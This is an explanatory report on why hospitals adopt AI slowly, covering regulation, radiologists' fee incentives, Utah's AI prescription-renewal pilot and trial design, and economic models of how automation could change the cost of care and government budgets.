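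But AI tools that recommend treatment also carry more risk than those that write notes, because bad advice may hurt someone, while a doctor can correct a bad note before signing it. Some clinical advice tools are also exempt from FDA approval, yet organisations are cautious about them because of safety and liability. Healthcare Dive reports that researchers said the risk of errors may be one reason hospitals use AI less to monitor patients and recommend treatment. The slower spread of these tools therefore doesn't show how much approval rules delay them.

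Hospitals all face the same FDA and federal privacy rules, so those rules can't by themselves explain why 86% of hospitals in larger systems used predictive AI but only 37% of independent ones did. The rules may widen the gap, however, because complying costs a small hospital almost as much as a large one. If checking and maintaining an AI tool costs $300,000 a year, that is $10 per admission for a hospital with 30,000 admissions and $100 for one with 3,000.

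Differences in AI use between industries follow the amount of digital information work more closely than the amount of regulation. Banks and insurers face many rules but use AI more than twice as often as shops do. Healthcare businesses use it at close to the national average rate.

Among US businesses that don't plan to use AI, the most common reason they give is that it doesn't apply to their work. Garcia Luna reports that roughly 20% mention safety concerns, and a similar share say they don't know enough about what AI can do. Some businesses that see no use for AI may also be mistaken, so better information might change their minds.

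Regulation plays a larger role in the European evidence, but not always through rules about AI. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. Industries used AI less where more businesses reported a lack of data or expertise, incompatible technology, or no use for AI. Over the period, these problems became more strongly linked to low use, while legal and privacy concerns became less so.

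Cette and colleagues also found less use of AI where regulation limited competition among suppliers of things like energy and communications, which could make AI more expensive to use. They found the same where strict rules on hiring and firing applied to industries with high staff turnover. These are correlations, and businesses may notice a lack of skills only after they start using AI. The findings also describe industries in general, not hospitals.

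Businesses in Britain most often said they did not use AI because they had no need for it or had limited skills, according to the government's *AI Adoption Research*. Fewer businesses mentioned ethical concerns, but those that did considered them the most serious barrier, followed by high costs and unclear regulation.

Most of this evidence concerns whether an organisation uses AI at all. Little of it covers whether AI can replace a clinician, which could save much more money. An independent hospital may avoid a scheduling tool because the tool doesn't work with its records system. But even a rich hospital with modern software can't let AI prescribe antibiotics without a clinician in a state that forbids it.

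### Why there are still so many radiologists

The FDA lists more than 1,000 approved AI-enabled devices, most of them for medical imaging. Yet the number of US radiologists has grown by 10% in ten years, according to *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026). The population grew by about 6% over a similar period, so there are slightly more radiologists per person.

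One explanation is that demand for scans grew faster than AI saved time. If AI cut the time per scan by 20% and the number of scans rose by 37.5%, radiologists would have to work 10% more hours in total. Radiologists also do work that image software doesn't, such as carrying out procedures and discussing results with other doctors. And the number of radiologists depends partly on the number of training places, so it is an imprecise measure of demand for their work.

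Approval doesn't mean the software can work alone, either. Most of these devices help a radiologist read a scan. Medicare pays for a professional's interpretation and written report, so a clinic that let AI issue the report might save the radiologist's time but lose the fee. Hundreds of approvals therefore don't guarantee automation in radiology, but that doesn't mean rules are unimportant.

In 2020, the main US radiology bodies told the FDA that they supported AI that assists radiologists but opposed AI that interprets scans without a doctor's confirmation. They opposed, for example, software that would identify normal scans so that no radiologist had to read them. They argued that such software might perform differently from one hospital to another. That is a real risk, but radiologists also had a financial interest in the outcome.

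### How payment can shape the rules

Fooken and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why clinicians might support AI at first and oppose it as it improves. The clinicians' gain from using AI in one case is:

gain = *B* − *θ* × *x*

Here *B* is what radiologists save on tasks that AI helps with, *θ* is their profit from one paid reading, and *x* is the number of paid readings that AI replaces per case. Suppose AI saves them $8 per scan by preparing images and taking measurements, and they make a $20 profit on each reading.

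| Scans AI can report alone | Saving per scan | Lost profit per scan | Radiologists' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8 | $0 | $8 |
| 30% | $8 | $6 | $2 |
| 60% | $8 | $12 | −$4 |
| 90% | $8 | $18 | −$10 |

In the model, radiologists benefit until AI can report 40% of scans alone, then start to lose money. They influence the insurer or government agency that decides where to use AI. The insurer or agency also considers patients, but it doesn't use AI everywhere that would benefit them.

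Suppose the agency gives $1 of benefit to patients twice as much weight as $1 of profit for radiologists. If radiologists lose $4 per scan, the agency won't extend AI to scans where patients would gain less than $2. If better AI raises that loss to $10, the threshold rises to $5. Patients then miss out on about $5 of benefit, rather than about $2, from the next scan the agency could have extended AI to.

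The agency might instead gain radiologists' support by requiring them to review more AI reports than patients need. AI use would spread, but patients and insurers would keep paying for unnecessary readings.

This model shows how clinicians' interests could slow automation but doesn't prove that they have, and Fooken and colleagues do not claim to know why any group took its position. The argument also depends on doctors earning a fee for each reading. Danish hospital doctors receive salaries, so AI that reports normal chest X-rays would not directly cut their pay. Researchers have tested such software on past scans from Danish public hospitals. If those hospitals adopt it sooner than American ones, that would support the model, though the two countries' hospitals differ in many other ways.

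### Reasons that have little to do with regulation

Records software is one of the clearest practical barriers to using AI in hospitals. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 80% got models from their records vendor. A hospital whose vendor offers few models has to buy or build its own and connect them to its records software. This probably helps explain the 40-point gap in predictive AI use between the leading vendor's customers and other hospitals. But those customers may also be larger and richer, so switching software wouldn't necessarily close the gap.

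Reorganising work is harder than installing a tool. If AI saves a doctor time but gives someone else more checking to do, as Ercole warns, the hospital has to change who handles routine cases and who handles exceptions. Most businesses that use AI have not made such changes, according to the NC Department of Commerce. Those that have most often introduced new workflows and trained staff.

Radiologists also have trouble combining their own judgement with AI's predictions, according to research cited by Fooken and colleagues. A hospital could buy an accurate tool and still get little benefit if its doctors overrule correct answers and accept wrong ones.

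Many tasks, particularly physical ones, still need a person. A chatbot can draft a builder's emails but can't put up a wall, which helps to explain why so few construction businesses use AI. Much of nursing and childcare is physical too. Looser rules on software would not change this, though better robots may.

Patients may also refuse AI care. The R Street Institute's *AI and Public Health Series Part 4* cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their healthcare provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. Attitudes may have changed as more people have used chatbots, and some people who dislike the idea might still accept a $4 renewal rather than wait a long time. Doctors have doubts too. In the AMA survey, 88% said strong evidence of safety was critical to wider adoption.

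Fee-for-service payment makes all these problems worse, because a hospital won't want to spend money on software and training that would reduce its revenue.

### The case for looser rules

Advocates of looser rules argue that the alternative to AI care is often no care. More than one in four American adults delay or avoid care because of cost, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. For someone who can't get an appointment and is about to run out of blood pressure pills, an imperfect AI service that renews prescriptions may be safer than stopping treatment.

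Autonomous AI could also spread the cost of a doctor over more patients. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, imagines AI handling so many routine tasks that each doctor could manage thousands more patients. If a doctor costs $300,000 a year and looks after 2,000 patients, the annual cost per patient is $150. With 5,000 patients, it would be $60, plus the cost of the software. Insurers and patients would benefit only if prices fell too.

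Evidence on nurses suggests that some restrictions on medical work raise prices. Fooken and colleagues cite a study in which prices fell after US states relaxed restrictions on nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and can do some of a doctor's work. Another study found an increase in routine care, though a third found no change in the number of patients. Researchers found no evidence that deaths or complications increased when states let nurse anaesthetists work without a doctor's supervision.

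These results support the argument that established professions can benefit from rules that patients don't need, as does research finding that political spending by doctors' groups influences state laws on what other clinicians may do. The studies show that states have sometimes been too cautious about who may provide care. But nurse practitioners have clinical training and can examine a patient, so the studies don't show that software is ready to do the same work.

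Supporters can cite Doctronic's 2025 report that its AI reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five urgent-care telehealth cases and chose a compatible treatment plan in 99% (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). But the company has an interest in the result, and agreement with a clinician doesn't prove that either was right. A different diagnosis matters less if the same treatment works for both conditions, but it could matter a lot if one of them is serious.

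### The case for keeping the rules

The main argument for strict rules is that mistakes can seriously hurt patients, who often can't judge a tool for themselves. ChatGPT Health, for example, missed about half of the emergencies in a published test. If a chatbot like that could also prescribe drugs, it might give heartburn medicine to a patient who was having a heart attack.

Even the existing rules have let weak tools spread. The FDA approved software to help detect breast cancer in 1998, and its use grew after Medicare began paying for it in 2001. Large studies later found that it did not make diagnosis more accurate, so insurers and patients had paid for software with no clear benefit. This supports demanding better evidence before paying for a tool, but not necessarily a longer approval process.

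Software can also repeat one error across a whole country. Suppose doctors and an AI system each make a serious mistake in one of every 10,000 prescription renewals. Either would make about 500 mistakes in five million renewals. The doctors' mistakes would vary, but a faulty software update could suddenly affect every patient who takes a particular drug. The company could correct the fault everywhere at once, but only if someone noticed it. Regulators therefore need a way to monitor the software after approval, as well as test it beforehand.

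Utah's promise not to enforce its professional conduct laws also doesn't settle who should compensate an injured patient. If one renewal in 10,000 caused $200,000 of harm, the average cost would be $20 per renewal, five times Doctronic's fee. A company that didn't have to pay for that harm could offer a low price while patients carried the risk. If the rate were one in a million, the average cost would be only 20 cents, so the size of the risk depends on how often serious mistakes happen.

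Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, compares permission to prescribe to a medical licence. He and other experts don't oppose AI prescribing, but they want AI systems to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train and take tests for years before they can practise. An exam alone wouldn't be enough, since an AI system can do well on written questions and still handle a confused patient badly.

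### What supervised trials can settle

A supervised trial can show how often doctors overrule the AI, what kinds of mistakes it makes and whether patients will use it. The trial can also test specific safeguards. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) discusses whether to require that Doctronic have access to a patient's health record. A pharmacy database can show that someone takes a blood pressure drug, but it may not show that a recent blood test found kidney damage. The state could give the AI access to the full record in a random half of cases, then see whether doctors overrule it less often there.

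Doctors who see the AI's answer first may be more likely to agree with it, so reviewers should decide each case before seeing the recommendation. Some cases should also go to two doctors, to measure how often doctors agree with each other. Agreeing with the AI 91% of the time is a good result if two doctors also agree 91% of the time, but not if they agree 99% of the time. Utah's AI office has started an independent review of Doctronic's results, and the new pilots have outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

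Small trials can't rule out rare harms. Utah planned to have doctors review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. Even if none of them had a serious problem, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence, or 12,000 in a million patients. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 patients with no serious problems.

Agreement with doctors also can't show whether AI prescribing improves health or saves money. To find out, Utah could randomly offer some patients the service and give others ordinary care, then compare missed doses, hospital visits and total spending. If the AI group had fewer office visits but more emergencies, the $4 renewals might be a bad deal.

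Doctors could also keep supervising AI after it starts working alone. If they checked a random 5% of a million renewals a year, at $5 per check, they would review 50,000 cases. This would add only 25 cents to the cost of the average renewal and would catch common errors that a trial of 250 patients could miss.

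## Would an economy with far more automation make care more affordable?

In an economy with far more automation, an hour's pay would probably buy more care than it does now, even if care became more expensive relative to goods. This depends on wages rising and on machines doing at least part of the care. Where taxes pay for care, governments might struggle to fund it, because automation shifts income from wages to profits, which many governments tax less than wages.

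Only about 2% of US businesses have used AI to do a task that an employee previously did, so the evidence comes mostly from economic models. These models can help work out the effects of a given amount of automation, but they can't predict how much will happen.

### More expensive in goods, cheaper in hours

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, divide the economy into public services, such as healthcare and education, and a market sector that produces everything else. Each product or service requires many tasks. Machines, including software, do some of them, and people do the rest. The unit cost is:

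*P* = (*R*/*A*)^*I* × *W*^(1 − *I*)

Here *I* is the share of tasks that machines do, *R*/*A* is the cost of a task done by machine, and *W* is the wage, which is the cost of the same task done by a person. Machines are cheaper, so a higher *I* lowers the cost at any given wage.

But automation also changes the wage. When goods become cheaper to make, companies compete for workers so that they can make more, and the wage rises until the savings are used up. If the price of market goods is set at 1, and *c* stands for ln(*A*/*R*), which is higher when machines are cheaper, the model gives:

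wage = exp[*c* × *Im* / (1 − *Im*)]

price of services relative to goods = exp[*c* × (*Im* − *Is*) / (1 − *Im*)]

*Im* is the automated share of tasks in the market sector and *Is* is the share in services. Dividing the price of a service by the wage gives the hours of work needed to buy it.

Suppose *c* is 0.5, and machines do 40% of the tasks in making goods and 30% of the tasks in care. The table shows what happens if these shares rise by five percentage points.

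| | Wage | Price of care relative to goods | Price of care in hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.396 | 1.087 | 0.779 |
| Goods and care both automate further | 1.505 | 1.095 | 0.727 |
| Only goods automate further | 1.505 | 1.146 | 0.761 |
| Both automate further, but machines become more expensive (*c* falls to 0.3) | 1.278 | 1.056 | 0.826 |

When both sectors automate, care becomes 0.8% more expensive relative to goods, because it still uses more labour and wages have risen by 8%. But workers earn those higher wages, so a unit of care that used to cost them about 47 minutes' pay now costs about 44.

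Even if only the production of goods is automated further, people need to work slightly fewer hours to pay for care, because machines already do some of the work of care and wages rise relative to the cost of a machine. If people did all the work of care, as in the earlier example of the medical consultation, the number of hours would never change.

These gains go to people whose pay rises with the average wage. A retired person whose pension only keeps up with the price of goods would pay 0.8% more for care in real terms if both sectors automated further, and 5.4% more if only the goods sector did. The model also assumes perfect competition, so buyers get all of any saving, whereas a hospital with few competitors could keep much of it.

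### What changes if wages fall

In the main version of the model, companies can rent as many machines as they want at a fixed world price. Bastani and colleagues also ran a version in which the number of machines can't grow. Using European data, they found that companies competing for machines push up the rental price until automating a task saves only 3% or 4% of its cost, instead of 20%. Displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, and wages fall by 9% to 10%.

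Care then becomes cheaper relative to goods because it uses so much labour. But wages fall further than the price of care, so in the model workers need about 4% more hours of pay to buy the same care. The last row of the table shows the same pattern. People who need care could therefore be worse off even as its price falls, unless they also own some of the machines.

This is more likely to happen in the short run, since companies can eventually build more machines. The current shortage of memory chips shows that supply can take years to catch up.

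Workers do better when machines are much cheaper than human labor, not just slightly cheaper. In the main European scenario, where automating a task at first saves 20% of its cost, wages rise by 2.8%. If it saved 30%, the same equations would give a wage rise of about 4.4%. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* similarly argues that workers gain most if AI is far better than people at the jobs it takes over.

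### Could governments afford the care?

Bastani and colleagues fitted their model to the 27 countries of the European Union. In their main scenario, which is an illustration and not a forecast, machines take over another 5 percentage points of tasks in the market sector and 2.5 points in public services. They compared a government that expands public services as demand grows with one that keeps them at the same level. Their measure of the deficit excludes interest on government debt.

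| | Services grow with demand | Services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Effect of service spending on the deficit, as a share of output | +0.09 points | −2.45 points |
| Effect of the shift from wages to profits | +0.79 points | +0.91 points |
| Total change in the deficit | +0.87 points | −1.54 points |

If services grow with demand, the deficit rises by nearly 1% of output even though the economy is 12% larger. The Baumol effect causes little of this rise, since public services become only 1.5% more expensive relative to goods. Most of it happens because tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy. EU governments collect about 37% of labour income but only 20% of income from capital, such as profits. When €4.50 of every €100 of income moves from workers to the owners of machines, governments lose about 78 cents in tax.

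If governments hold public services fixed, the deficit falls by 1.5% of output, but patients and pupils get no more than before while private consumption grows by 17%. Governments could instead expand these services by 7.3% without raising the deficit, which is less than the 11.3% that people would want.

Automating public services as fast as the market sector would make the deficit rise slightly more, by 0.92 points instead of 0.87. Each service would be cheaper, but people would want more of them, and all the extra income would go to lightly taxed capital. If AI instead makes public workers more productive without replacing them, such as by helping doctors reach a diagnosis faster, care becomes cheaper and the deficit falls, because labour keeps its share of income.

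The deficit also depends on who owns the additional machines. If foreign investors owned all of them and paid tax only in their own countries, the deficit would rise by 2.9 points whether or not services grew. This is a realistic concern for Europe if American companies own most of the AI. Taxing the income where the machines are used would limit the rise to 0.8 points if services grew with demand and 0.2 points if they stayed fixed.

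Governments could also offset the shortfall by letting pensions and other cash benefits grow more slowly than the economy. If benefits rose only with consumer prices, their share of output would fall by 2.0 points, more than enough to cover the 0.87-point shortfall. But recipients would fall behind everyone else, and many of them are old or ill and need the most care.

The size of the deficit depends heavily on tax rates, which governments can change. The increase ranges from 0.41 points in Luxembourg, which taxes labour and capital at fairly similar rates, to 1.43 points in Slovakia, where the gap between the two rates is much larger. The model assumes full employment. If automation put people out of work, governments would lose more tax revenue and pay more in benefits.

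### Do a few human tasks hold back growth?

Economists disagree widely about how much automation to expect and how fast it would make people richer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones combine automation with the Baumol effect and argue that growth may be limited by whatever is essential but hard to improve. In one example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Eventually they do almost everything, yet workers still earn about two-thirds of all income because the few tasks left to them are indispensable and expensive. That would be good for carers' pay, but it wouldn't make care cheap.

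Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks "weak links". They calculate how much richer the economy would be if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

Here *s* is those tasks' share of the economy, and *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Software is about 2% of the US economy. If *σ* is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only 2%, since people would still need houses, food and nurses. Mental work that people could do remotely on a computer is about a third of the economy. With Jones and Tonetti's preferred *σ* of 0.3, automating all of it would raise output by just under 20%. If *σ* were 0.75, output would more than triple. The result therefore depends heavily on *σ*, which is estimated from past data.

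In their simulations, automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at its usual 2% a year. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to the latest figures in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026).

Growth after that depends on whether people still have to do some tasks. If people always had to do 5% of them, unlimited automation of the rest would make output about 3.6 times as large. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Their examples of work that people will probably do for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten class. If machines could eventually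 do every task, growth would keep accelerating.

Critics think the model underestimates AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that it spreads new ideas across all tasks, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. The model also leaves out AI that improves itself and digital workers that companies can add quickly. Coey admits that it is much easier to suggest these changes than to model them. However, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, describe a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, based on faster automation than Jones assumes.

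The economist Daron Acemoglu is at the other extreme. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. If AI affected 5% of tasks and saved 13% of their cost, for example, productivity would rise by 0.65%. He estimated a gain of at most 0.66% over ten years. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that he put the gain at about 0.55% in June 2026. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same approach with different data and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's original estimate.

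Acemoglu's forecast is probably too low for the whole decade, because better AI raises both the number of tasks it can do and the saving on each. He thinks very large gains are possible but would require something close to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can. His forecast could still hold for a few years if businesses remain slow to automate tasks.

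### Can people become much richer while growth slows?

Slow growth in the whole economy doesn't rule out large gains in living standards. Coey (2025) illustrates this with an economy that produces only houses and computer code, which people always want in equal amounts. Suppose it has 100 workers, and each can produce one house or one unit of code a year. At first, 50 people build houses and 50 write code. AI then makes coding more and more productive, so programmers move into building. Eventually almost everyone builds houses, and the economy produces nearly 100 of each a year.

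People end up twice as rich, but growth falls to zero because nobody has become faster at building. Code is still improving rapidly, but it has become so cheap that it makes up very little of total spending. If code output grows 50% a year and code is 1% of spending, it adds only half a percentage point to growth.

The number of houses in this example doubled without any improvement in building, which is encouraging for care. Automation elsewhere could likewise free people to become nurses and carers. This move would be harder than the one in the example, since programmers would have to retrain and may not want to.

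But an hour of a carer's time would still cost the average worker an hour's pay. People would be better off because the rest of their pay would buy more.

Coey also points out that innovation can create substitutes for services that are slow to improve. Few people pay for a live string quartet to hear Beethoven, because they can play a recording. In care, the best substitute may be better health. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that AI research on diseases such as Alzheimer's and cancer could matter more for people's wellbeing than faster growth. A drug that prevented dementia would remove the need for night-time dementia care, even if machines could never help provide it.

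### What robots that do physical care would change

If robots could lift, wash, feed and watch over people, machines could do a much larger share of care. The next table continues the earlier example, with machines doing 45% of the tasks in making goods and *c* still at 0.5.

| Share of care tasks that machines do | Price of care relative to goods | Price of care in hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.095 | 0.727 |
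| 45% | 1.000 | 0.664 |
| 70% | 0.797 | 0.529 |
| 100% | 0.607 | 0.403 |

Once care is more automated than the production of goods, the Baumol effect reverses and care becomes cheaper than goods. If machines did all the work, the price of care would fall to the cost of the machines. The model assumes machines cost the same in both sectors, but a robot that can safely lift a frail person may cost more than one that moves boxes.

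The saving also depends on whether the robot replaces the carer's hours or only some of the carer's tasks. Suppose a family pays someone $20 an hour to stay from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. with a grandmother who has dementia. A $60,000 robot that lasts four years could do the job instead, with one remote worker watching over ten homes.

| | Carer | Robot | Remote worker | Total per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
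| Carer only | $200 | $0 | $0 | $200 |
| Robot with remote supervision | $0 | $41 | $20 | $61 |
| Robot, but a carer still has to be there | $200 | $41 | $0 | $241 |

In the last row, the robot might do nine-tenths of the work without saving any money. If the grandmother sometimes wakes up frightened and only a person can calm her, someone has to be in the house all night. Robots could save money sooner in a nursing home, where one carer could respond to many residents.

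Partial automation may raise carers' pay. Jones argues that automating three-quarters of a job can make the remaining quarter more valuable, and he thinks this has happened with radiologists. Automating the whole job, he argues, lowers wages. Robots that did only the lifting would make care less exhausting and perhaps safer, but might hardly lower its price.

Physical automation may also take a long time. Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles organised by the US military's research agency. Faster AI research could shorten the wait for care robots, but someone would still have to test them around people who are easily hurt. States would also have to change rules such as minimum staff numbers in nurseries before a robot could count as staff.

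Some families will want a human carer even if a robot is just as good. The average worker could afford as much human care as before, though it might come to seem extravagant next to a cheap robot.
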